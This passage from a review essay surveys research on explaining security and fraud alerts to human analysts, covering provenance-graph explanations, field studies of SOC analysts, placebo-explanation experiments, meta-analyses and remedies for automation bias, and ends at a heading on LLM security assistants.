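Other researchers have responded by changing how SHAP removes a feature. Some versions, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues review, use only replacement values that fit the rest of the record, much like Mishra and colleagues' method for water plants. But as Sundararajan and Najmi objected, if two features usually rise together and the model uses only one, these versions can give credit to both. That is a serious flaw for a developer who wants to find a shortcut, but it may be acceptable or even helpful for an operator who wants to know what was unusual about the traffic.

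### Explanations in analysts' terms

A feature list headed by "backward inter-arrival time" means little to many analysts, even if it is faithful to the model. Two recent systems explain alerts as chains of events on a computer. *CyberShapley* (2025) draws the event sequence behind an alert as a set of small graphs and highlights the ones that contributed most to the detector's output. Analysts are meant to focus on those and disregard the rest. That is risky if the attributions are wrong, as at the water plants, where the manipulated sensor sometimes had one of the smallest errors. The *CyberShapley* abstract reports an evaluation on two datasets of recorded events and mentions no results from analysts.

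*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) describes a system built on KAIROS, a detector that records activity on a computer as a provenance graph. The points of the graph are programs, files and network connections, and the lines between them are events, such as a program reading a file. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what happened before and treats a poor prediction as an anomaly. It collects anomalies in 15-minute windows and raises an alert when enough of them involve the same programs or files.

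PROVEX takes the 25 most surprising events in a window and uses three methods to search for the lines in the graph that led to their high scores. One method treats the importance of each line as uncertain and tries many possibilities. PROVEX then produces a ranked list of events.

The researchers tested it on one recorded attack of 6 April 2018, from a US defence research programme. The top event was the web server starting a command shell, a program that accepts typed commands. The shell's use of a suspicious file and its connection to an outside address came below it. An analyst can understand and check this much more easily than a feature such as byte 49, because a web server rarely has a good reason to open a shell.

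When Dhanuka and Rastogi deleted the top event from the graph, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Deleting either of two low-ranked events changed the score by 3% or less. This supports the ranking, although the methods had selected events partly by their effect on the same score. Deletion may also create an impossible history, in which a shell reads files without ever having been started. El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe the same problem for tables of features.

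There is very little evidence about how people use these explanations. Dhanuka and Rastogi state that they did no formal user study and that their claims about usability rest on intuition and limited feedback. The dashboard that would show analysts the explanations is still only planned. In their own test, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless events in a window after the attack, such as unusual behaviour by a maintenance program. PROVEX correctly highlighted the events that had caused the alert, but the researchers acknowledge that such an explanation "might justify a false positive". An analyst could see the maintenance program at the top of the list and close the alert, or could take the clear, specific explanation as a reason to believe the alert.

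## Security analysts: what they want explained and what they can explain

Few researchers who develop explanations for alerts have tried them on working analysts, though some have asked analysts what they want a detector to explain. Hardly anyone has checked how well analysts explain their own decisions, although the result bears on how much explanation it is reasonable to demand of a machine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) searched 257 publications and found only one earlier study that came close, in which four analysts picked their reasons from prepared answers.

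### Six cases in thirty minutes

In April 2025, the researchers gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own security operations centre in the German-Austrian-Swiss region. The cases consisted of 24 alerts from some weeks earlier and about 35,000 logged events. The analysts had their usual tools, including a platform that collects logs and alerts from the whole network and a database of the organisation's devices. For each case, they had to decide whether the alert was real or false and write down why. They had 30 minutes for all six and could not use AI or consult one another.

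| What had happened | Type of alert | Correct decisions, of 12 | Also correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for security weaknesses | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions from a Wi-Fi device | False | 9 | 3 |
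| Malicious script, quarantined by security software | Real | 10 | 4 |

Of the analysts' 72 decisions, 60 (83%) were correct. According to the paper's summary, 22 (31%) were both correct and correctly explained, although its results for the individual cases add up to 23. Either way, the analysts gave no valid reason for more than 60% of their correct decisions.

Part of this gap is due to luck, because a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than a reason. Nine of the 12 unsuccessful decisions were wrong and three were blank. If analysts guessed when they didn't know the answer, and were right half the time, nine wrong answers would imply about nine lucky ones. That would leave about 51 informed decisions, still more than twice the number of valid explanations. The analysts also recognised the two real attacks in 19 of 24 decisions, so they weren't simply dismissing everything.

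### The scanner and the developers

In the easiest case, 15 alerts reported that a machine was probing others on the network to see which connections they accepted. The machine was the organisation's own server running Nessus, a program that looks for security weaknesses, and the device database listed its role. All 12 analysts closed the case, and eight gave a reason equivalent to "Nessus scan". One of the other four wrote "client access to the internet", which would fit almost any harmless connection.

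The second case involved 1,340 outbound connections over two days from the developers' part of the network. They were harmless because a firewall rule written for developers allowed them. Eleven analysts correctly called the alerts false, but only one gave the reason, "developer test". One of the three people who marked the answers rejected even that as too vague.

Another analyst wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a free operating system. This wasn't strictly incorrect, but this centre treats software downloads as real alerts because they can conceal malicious activity, so the analyst's explanation was a reason to investigate further. An analyst who reasons like this will be right about the developers but wrong about the same download on an accountant's computer. The record of correct decisions doesn't reveal this weakness, just as test accuracy didn't reveal the shortcuts in the intrusion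 detectors that Jacobs and colleagues examined.

### How the researchers marked the answers

The markers generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood why the alert was real or false, or if another analyst could have used it. It was not enough to repeat the name of the alert, "Suspected Botnet", or to say that the security software had recognised a file as malicious, because that is true of every alert from that software. The markers accepted an explanation that a PowerShell script (a small program for controlling Windows) was suspicious because it had come from the Edge browser.

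Many machine explanations would also fail this test. For example, "The anomaly score exceeded the threshold" is true of every alert from an anomaly detector. A feature ranking would pass only if it showed an analyst why this particular event deserved attention.

The three markers initially agreed on 82% of the answers. Two of them, who had also helped to choose the cases, settled the rest, and the one with inside knowledge of the centre had the final say. The marking required that knowledge, because an outsider could not have known that "developer test" was the right answer. But because the markers initially disagreed on almost a fifth of the answers, the 31% could easily have been several points higher or lower.

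The Windows case raises a larger doubt. Windows computers routinely contact a Microsoft address to check whether they are online, and the paper's overview of the cases lists the resulting alerts as false and trivial. However, a footnote states that the device, a load balancer that distributes traffic among servers, should never have produced this traffic, and calls the case "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the nine analysts credited with a correct decision were wrong and the other three were right, which lowers the total number of correct decisions to 54 of 72 (75%).

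Both descriptions could be true, because the alert may have been wrong about an attack but right about a badly configured device. The paper doesn't resolve this, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Without the Windows case, the analysts made 60 decisions, of which 51 (85%) were correct and 21 (35%) were correctly explained.

Twelve people at one site cannot represent the profession, and Moosmann and colleagues do not claim they do. The centre helped with the design and the marking, which could have biased the results, but it is unlikely to have wanted this outcome.

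### Confidence, experience and "missing" information

Analysts who were confident or had more experience in IT did not reliably give better explanations. One with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own ability as low explained several cases correctly. A third finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence, but hadn't looked at details such as addresses and domains, and gave "action was prevented, it is OK" as one reason.

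The researchers attribute good performance to method, reporting that the three best analysts compared several fields in the logs, looked up machines in the device database and searched for related events. This link is more an impression than a measurement. Two of those three analysts gave only two valid explanations each, the same as four other participants, while one analyst outside that group gave three.

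Participants often complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for, such as the role of a machine or the owner of an address, was in the logs or the device database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts had trouble finding and filtering it in time. Two of the cases are consistent with this. A single database entry identified the scanner, and the useful clue in the Windows case was among 31,518 events.

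It fits the developer case less well. Elsewhere, the paper notes that this case depended on business knowledge that the logs did not contain, so the complaint may have been fair in the case that analysts explained worst. In the questionnaire, 92% said that they consult colleagues when unsure, but the experiment did not allow this.

### Reasons that people cannot state

These results may mean that analysts need help working out and expressing their reasons. Moosmann and colleagues concede that some may have known why an alert was false but explained it badly, and they recommend regular practice. Most participants also found the 30 minutes too short, and written reasons suffer first when time runs out.

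Research on junior analysts supports this reading. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, had five interns at another centre think aloud during 400 investigations. The interns often relied on assumptions or unstated knowledge without considering all the relevant evidence. Earlier work by Kersten had proposed a fixed order for an investigation:

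1. Check whether the alert is relevant to the organisation at all.
2. Look for related alerts.
3. Find out what the affected machine is and how it has been behaving.
4. Look for evidence of the attack itself and of whether it succeeded.

Following these steps raised the odds of a correct decision by 167%. An analyst who is right 60% of the time would then be right about 80% of the time. In a second experiment, four other junior analysts used a tool based on the same steps and gathered more of the relevant information on serious alerts with fewer actions. Working through the four steps also gives an analyst most of what a written explanation needs.

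The other reading is that expert judgement can be sound even when the expert cannot state the reasons for it. An experienced analyst may recognise normal traffic much as people recognise a face. Some participants in the 2026 study confirmed that they had called an alert false because the activity felt normal. Kersten and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that stress the role of such tacit knowledge in security operations centres. On this view, a bad explanation shows only that people are poor at reporting how they reached a decision.

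The 2026 study is a weak test of this view, because none of its participants had worked as a security analyst for more than three years. A better test would change one detail of a case, for instance by moving the developers' traffic to a machine in the accounts department. Analysts with tacit skill should then change their decision, even if they couldn't say why. Analysts who had relied on a vague sense that the traffic was normal would probably close the alert again.

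If analysts need help with reasons, a system should supply the missing reason in a form they can check, such as "a firewall rule for developers permits this traffic". Feature attribution cannot do this unless the rule is among the model's inputs. However, analysts may copy the machine's reason without thinking about it. Some participants pasted the platform's output into the answer box, and would presumably do the same with a well-written machine explanation. That would improve their reports, but not necessarily their understanding.

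There are good reasons to ask a detector for explanations, even if analysts can judge well without stating theirs. It is hard to judge a detector by its record alone, because analysts may never find out that an alert they dismissed was a real attack. A detector that relies on a shortcut will also repeat its mistake on every network where it is installed, whereas colleagues can question an analyst about a doubtful decision. Analysts also have to give reasons when they hand over cases, write incident reports and answer to auditors, because other people may not be able to review a decision based on tacit skill alone.

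### Checking the model or understanding the event

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who use, build, study or manage security tools. Only two had the job title "security analyst", and seven were managers. The researchers recruited them between November 2021 and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so the participants were not thinking of chatbots that explain alerts in prose.

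One manager compared the output of machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which leaves the driver to find out what is wrong. Most participants found such tools hard to use. More were satisfied with rules, because an analyst can trace an alert back to the rule that raised it. But rule sets grow complicated, and the analyst who reads a rule is often not the person who wrote it. The same manager described staff who came across a signature (a rule that describes a known attack), asked "Who wrote the signature?" and went to find the author. A researcher who worked with both types of tool said checking either one meant searching old data for false alerts.

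The 2026 field study supports this point: its analysts had trouble explaining alerts even though all of them came from the centre's standard rules and no machine-learning model was involved. Replacing a model with rules makes the detector easier to inspect, but does not by itself give an analyst a reason for the decision.

Mink and colleagues then described four kinds of explanation: the most important features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address concerned. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants thought each kind would be helpful, while two believed none would be enough. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the event itself.

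These aims call for different information. Participants thought a confidence score could help with the first aim, and one manager suggested investigating by hand whenever confidence was below 70%. Nobody thought the score would help them understand an event. Highlighted features and similar cases could help with both aims, but participants wanted the similar cases to be recent and to come from their own network. One developer recalled that examples from a wider population had confused people. Mink and colleagues conclude that research has concentrated on explaining the model and neglected context about the event.

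### SHAP and LIME in front of analysts

In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) showed feature attributions to ten people from one Norwegian security operations centre. Participants compared two alerts about a network scan. One came from a rule that triggered at more than 50 connection requests a second from one source. The other came from a neural network and was shown with the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest.

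Reactions were mostly favourable. One participant said the methods showed features "I never would have thought of checking" and saved work by putting the most important ones first. But participants felt that the machine-learning alert did not explain enough for the actual decision, and that neither alert had an advantage in analysis time. Nobody timed them or recorded whether they made better decisions.

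The unfamiliar features may not have been real insights. *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment* (Eriksson, 2022), the master's thesis behind the paper, reproduces the sheets that participants saw. The top-ranked feature under both methods was a field that marks the end of a packet's headers. It occurred in seven of the 13,980 attack records and in none of the 93,007 normal ones. Its presence therefore always indicated an attack in these data, but 99.95% of the attack records lacked it.

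The next feature was a "time to live" of 254, which occurred in more than 99% of the attack records and 28% of the normal ones. Jacobs and colleagues had shown that another detector used the same counter as a shortcut. Eriksson did not test whether his model had learned a similar shortcut. Participants who had never thought of checking these features could not tell whether they were a useful discovery or an accident of the dataset.

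The numbers were also hard to interpret. SHAP and LIME both gave the first feature a score of 0.18, and one participant said an analyst would not know whether that was high or low. The sheet listed the sum of the SHAP values as 8.2, which is hard to reconcile with a model whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the true sum was 0.82, the first feature accounted for about a fifth of it. Participants preferred a short text that compared how often each value occurred in attacks and in normal traffic.

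Eriksson built the system and conducted the interviews himself, and according to the consent form he chose participants partly because they knew him, so they may have judged the system more kindly than strangers would have. Two of their requests are more convincing because they went against the design. Many wanted to understand the model as a whole, although Eriksson and Grov had assumed that only data scientists needed this and had planned to hide such details. Participants also wanted much more context. One said that an alert is nearly worthless by itself and that "it is the context (enrichment) that brings value".

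The context the analysts wanted in an alert included what it is looking for, which machines belong to the organisation, what services those machines run, how often the same rule or model has been wrong before, and what earlier analysts concluded. They also found it useful to know the sensor's position, because a sensor outside the firewall also records connections that the firewall then blocks.

### More to read, and more ways to go wrong

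All this context takes time to read, and participants in the study by Mink and colleagues worried about overload. Some also feared that a wrong explanation could do harm, for example by persuading an analyst that a real attack was a false alert. One analyst proposed telling users that the machine can be wrong and showing them the evidence against its conclusion. This would be sensible, but it would give users more to read.

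Participants disagreed about whether a tool should advise them on what to do next. One manager wanted a list of addresses and ports to block during an attack, but recognised that specific instructions are riskier than a general explanation if they are wrong. Another pointed out that his centre already had playbooks, written procedures that its leadership reviews regularly. A tool's advice might merely repeat or even contradict them.

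A security engineer suggested showing how experienced colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. This could save time, but it could also pass on decisions without sound reasons. For example, if the analysts in the 2026 study had filed their answers on the developer traffic, the next person to see such an alert would have found that 11 colleagues had judged it false but only one had recorded why.

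## Experiments that gave operators explanations

Security analysts say explanations would help them, and the Boxberg power-plant operators gave top ratings to a chart that nobody had tested on a real diagnosis. Researchers have to score people's decisions to find out whether explanations improve them.

### The comparison that isolates an explanation

A useful experiment has at least three conditions: people decide alone, with the AI's output, or with the output and an explanation. Without the second condition, researchers can't separate the explanation's effect from the output's.

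*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants made a decision, received advice from an AI that was right 58% of the time, and then decided again. Their final decisions were more accurate than their first ones with every style of explanation, but also with no explanation. Accuracy rose by between 2.6 and 11.8 percentage points for people who received only the advice, compared with 0.4 to 7.8 for people who also saw an explanation based on features.

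Researchers also need to score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong, because appropriate reliance means following the AI's correct verdicts and overruling its wrong ones. For example, if a detector gives a verdict on 100 events and is wrong about 20 of them, an operator who relies on it appropriately would overrule those 20 verdicts and follow the other 80.

| Operators see | Right verdicts followed, of 80 | Wrong verdicts overruled, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
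|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Verdict and explanation | 72 | 7 | 79 |

In this invented example, the explanation raises the operators' accuracy by five points, but they catch three fewer of the detector's errors. They follow the detector more often, which improves accuracy overall because the detector is usually right. Operators who never overruled it would have scored 80. The explanation has made the operators worse at their job if they are employed to catch the detector's errors.

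In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice based on several types of data, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

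Two other experiments from 2026 found no gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people who saw only the AI's prediction followed accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones. Written explanations from a language model made them follow both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for the inaccurate ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave participants information in stages. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose after the explanation, but their accuracy did not. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the one-point drop in accuracy is too small to be meaningful.

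These results do not carry over directly to a queue of alerts. In most of these experiments the AI is right more often than not, whereas fewer than 1% of the alerts in the opening section's example were real. An analyst who closed every alert in that queue would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every attack the detector had caught. A security experiment therefore has to report how many real alerts people close and how long they spend on false ones. Explanations cannot help with attacks the detector misses, because those attacks raise no alert to explain.

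### What the security studies measured

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 24. They used the interviews to draw a "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls when there is too much. To make the curve, they coded analysts' statements for trust and for complexity of explanation, then averaged the results. The curve summarises what analysts said about trust and does not show whether that trust was deserved.

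Rastogi and colleagues found that participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. They present this as a reason to build better explanations, but it is more worrying than they suggest because it could equally be automation bias.

Their paper also briefly reports a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts. Analysts averaged 3.3 minutes per alert with explanations adapted to their role, compared with 4.1 minutes with basic explanations, and reported 18% lower mental workload. Their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%. The paper does not report how many analysts took part or how accurate their decisions were. Trust that matches the model's confidence is not necessarily appropriate, because a model can be confident and wrong.

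*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured how accurately twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students classified simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Each participant classified 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation. The counterfactual style stated what would have changed the AI's recommendation and sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The combined style showed a confidence bar, and users could open written reasons beneath it.

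| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence and written reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Each explanation style accounts for 96 decisions, so the best and worst styles differ by about 17 decisions. The difference is sizeable, but its cause is unclear because the study had no condition without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right or how well people did when it was wrong. If 95% of the AI's recommendations were correct, for example, the combined style might have scored highest because it made people more likely to follow them.

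The same gap affects the study's "trust calibration" score, which was 77.9 for the combined style and 54.2 for the confidence display. The score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score could mean well-placed trust or just a high level of trust. Rajhans, who manages software engineers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, does note that novices tended to trust the written reasons too much, and calls for larger studies in working centres.

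### Less data instead of more explanation

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried an assistant that selects which groups of data, such as packet counts or payload information, are worth looking at for a given alert. It learned to make this selection from software agents that stood in for analysts. It shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack but does not recommend an answer.

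Thirteen people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of three conditions. The table shows how many of the 13 classified each type of alert correctly.

| Type of alert | All the data | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear attack | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Clearly harmless | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| False alarm by the model | 0 | 7 | 0 |
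| Attack the model had missed | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| All four types | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

People did better with the selection than with all the data, and better than ContextBuddy alone, which was right on nine of the twelve alerts. They were also faster. Most of the improvement came from the false alarms, where operators most need help.

However, this experiment varied the amount of data and did not test explanations. Participants apparently had SHAP explanations in all three conditions, since they reported relying on them about equally in each. The results also depend on very few alerts. Everyone saw the same four in the third condition, which always came last, so the zero for false alarms may reflect one hard case. Participants said the full and selected data seemed like two versions of the assistant, and they didn't know which to believe when the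 two conflicted.

Participants made far better decisions with the selection than with all the data, but their average trust in the explanations was slightly lower (4.95 versus 5.23). Anyone who had compared the two designs only by a trust questionnaire would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

Kersten and colleagues built a tool for junior analysts that sits inside the centre's normal alert screen and has a tab for each of the four steps of an investigation. Clicking an item runs the search for it, for example to find how often the same alert has occurred before. The tool does not show the model's reasons.

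Four interns used the tool for 36 investigations, and the researchers compared them with the five interns they had observed a year earlier. When investigating real attacks, the interns with the tool always looked at related alerts and always checked what the rule was meant to detect. The earlier interns did so in 50% and 80% of investigations, respectively. The median number of actions was 5.5 with the tool, compared with 8 for the earlier group.

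The interns also gathered more information on harmless alerts, but they did not take fewer actions. Some kept searching after they had found enough to close the alert. Kersten and colleagues do not report whether the tool made decisions more accurate, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result only concerns how thoroughly the interns worked, but it is based on observed behaviour rather than opinion.

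### Fraud reviewers and a more realistic test

The most informative experiments with professionals come from fraud detection. Analysts at an online retailer review payments that a model flags as suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse automatically. Like security analysts, they work quickly through a stream of mostly harmless cases.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three of these analysts 1,300 past transactions. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

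The score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy from 62% to 51%, close to chance. Adding explanations appeared to bring accuracy back up to between 57% and 60%, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a score alone is harmful and that an explanation repairs some of the harm.

The experiment differed from the analysts' normal work in three important ways. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% on the job. The analysts could not pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Every error counted the same, regardless of the item's price.

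Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same three analysts but restored the 15% fraud rate, allowed escalation and used 500 transactions in each condition. They also added two placebo explanations. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

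The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Under the settings used, approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss because it brings charges and attracts more fraud. Refusing a legitimate one counts as an $80 loss because the customer may pay another way or never return.

| Analysts see | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Fraud caught, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
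|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

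This time the score raised accuracy and saved almost 28 seconds per decision. Most of the saving came from fewer escalations, each of which counted as ten minutes of a senior analyst's time. The explanations did not measurably improve the quality of decisions, and they reduced the time saved by 6 to 16 seconds.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, while catching no fraud. LIME had the highest accuracy of all the conditions but also the largest loss of revenue. It also increased the share of decisions analysts were sure of to 36%, from 24% with the score alone.

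The analysts also caught less fraud with explanations than without them. Each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the drop amounts to seven or eight cases and may be due to chance. But it fits the finding that analysts who saw explanations generally refused fewer transactions.

In the placebo conditions, analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations instead of genuine ones. They rated these explanations as poor, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but their decisions cost the company no more than usual. If they had been relying on the genuine explanations, the placebos should have made their decisions more costly. The placebo conditions came last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore the explanations by then.

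The fixed order is a weakness because SHAP came first and may have seemed slower than it was. Three analysts at one retailer are also a very small sample. The second study changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change reversed the earlier result. However, researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, took part in both studies and had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

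Explanations may have had little chance of helping with these transactions because the model had already handled the clear cases, and those left for the analysts had mid-range scores. An explanation of such a score can accurately list reasons on both sides without helping the analyst decide.

### What larger reviews find

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. On average, people given AI output with an explanation did better than people working alone, but only slightly better than people given the output without an explanation (7,706 participants in the second comparison). Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

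Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) conducted a much larger review on a broader question in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a common scale for results measured in different units. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

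The same researchers' earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found the same pattern. So a person and an AI system working together are often less accurate than the better of the two alone. Results vary enormously between experiments, however, and neither review's average predicts what would happen in a particular control room.

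Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger improvements in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. These improvements are relative to people working alone, so they don't necessarily conflict with Haag's less favorable result for explanations. They may also have come from stronger AI or more suitable tasks in those experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, and their review excluded simple predictive models, which many alert systems use.

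### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered a reason for these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps a person make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. An account of how the model reached the answer does not do this by itself. The argument has three steps:

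1. To do better than the AI, a person has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps with this only if it makes the answer easier to check.
3. In most tasks, the answer remains hard to check whatever the explanation.

A maze is an exception to the third step. Finding the way out may take minutes, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can see within seconds whether it goes through a wall. A fraud score is more typical. An operator who knows that the delivery address raised the score still doesn't know whether the cardholder placed the order, but could find out by phoning them.

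Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave experts heat maps marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heat maps than with unexplained AI. An expert can look at the marked spot and judge whether there is a defect, whereas a fraud analyst given a list of six features has nothing comparable to inspect.

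Some explanations of alerts are easier to check than others. An analyst can check in the logs whether a web server started a command shell, or look up whether a firewall rule permits the developers' traffic. It is much harder to check what a high attribution for a packet's time to live implies. These explanations may all be equally faithful, so on this view faithfulness does not determine whether an explanation helps.

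The first step of the argument is sound if "better than the AI" means better on the same cases. The second is more doubtful, because an explanation can give people reason to distrust an answer without enabling them to verify it. Someone who sees that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting" has good reason to doubt its answer, even without knowing the right one.

Fok and Weld could reply that a model with a bad reason may still be right in the case at hand, so the user cannot tell from the warning what to decide. The placebo conditions give this some support, because the fraud analysts recognised useless explanations and still decided much as before. The objection to their view is stronger for developers, who can respond to a warning by repairing the model, as they could after reading Trustee's trees.

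Another objection is that an explanation can make checking faster without completing it. A ranking that puts the level sensor first sends the operator to the right gauge, but it does not prove that the tank is overfull. This is consistent with the argument if verification is a matter of degree. Accuracy still matters, because a ranking that names the wrong sensor makes checking slower than no ranking at all.

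People can also check answers without an explanation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, participants who received the AI's advice without an explanation made final decisions that were more accurate than both their first decisions and the AI's. They must have known something that the AI did not. Similarly, a security analyst may know that the developers are running a test this week, which no explanation of the model's reasoning would reveal.

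The most serious problem with this argument is that it can become circular, because a supporter can judge whether an explanation enabled verification by whether it improved decisions. A fair test would measure the effort of checking separately. Researchers could time how long people need to confirm or refute an answer with each explanation, use those times to predict which explanation will help, and then compare decisions. None of the security experiments described here did this.

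Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Judged by outcome, it is a mistake to follow any answer that turns out to be wrong, while the strategy is judged by whether following the AI was reasonable given what the person knew. An operator who trusts a detector with a good record may follow a sensible strategy and still miss an attack. Researchers almost always judge reliance by outcome in experiments, but someone reviewing an operator's conduct after an incident would need to consider the strategy too.

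### Remedies for automation bias and their cost

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see an AI's answer, so that they don't accept it too easily. A system can ask for their own decision first, delay the AI's answer, or show it only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI answers with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who already enjoyed demanding thought benefited most.

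Singh and colleagues warn that delaying recommendations may lead people to rely on the AI too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust it. Experiments on forced reflection, like those on explanations, therefore need to score responses to right and wrong AI answers separately, because people who reject more wrong answers may also reject more right ones.

A compulsory pause of 30 seconds on each of the 10,098 alerts in the opening section's example would add 84 hours to the 337 that the team already needs. If the pause reduced the share of real alerts that analysts close by mistake from 20% to 10%, they would catch about ten more of the 99 real alerts, at more than eight hours of added work per extra alert caught. That might be worthwhile for an intrusion at a water plant but not for every failed login. A team could instead require the pause only before someone closes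 an alert about a critical machine. For 500 such alerts, the pauses would add about four hours.

Counterfactuals slow people down more gently, by giving them something to try. In Rajhans's experiment, they took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons and produced the highest workload, but also better accuracy. Rajhans also recommends showing evidence against the AI's conclusion, stating what its training data left out, and logging which explanations an analyst opened as evidence of diligence. However, opening an explanation does not prove that the analyst checked anything.

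Breaking the advice into parts can make people less likely to reject it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who saw separate advice for each type of data overrode wrong advice less often than those who saw only one combined answer.

Training takes operators' time before the shift instead of during it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected what people could learn about a system's strengths and weaknesses. To learn these, people need to find out when the system was wrong. Fraud analysts eventually get this feedback, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. Security analysts may not, so a centre would have to provide it, for example by replaying recorded attacks with known answers, as Kersten and colleagues did for their experiments.

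## Security assistants that explain alerts in prose

Analysts who have seen feature rankings usually ask for more context. Large language models can supply it in full sentences, and many can also search logs and databases. Researchers and vendors now use them to investigate an alert and write a report on what happened and why it matters. The report is easier to read than a SHAP chart but can be harder to check, because one paragraph may mix log entries, another model's output and guesswork.

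### One packet through PAIEL

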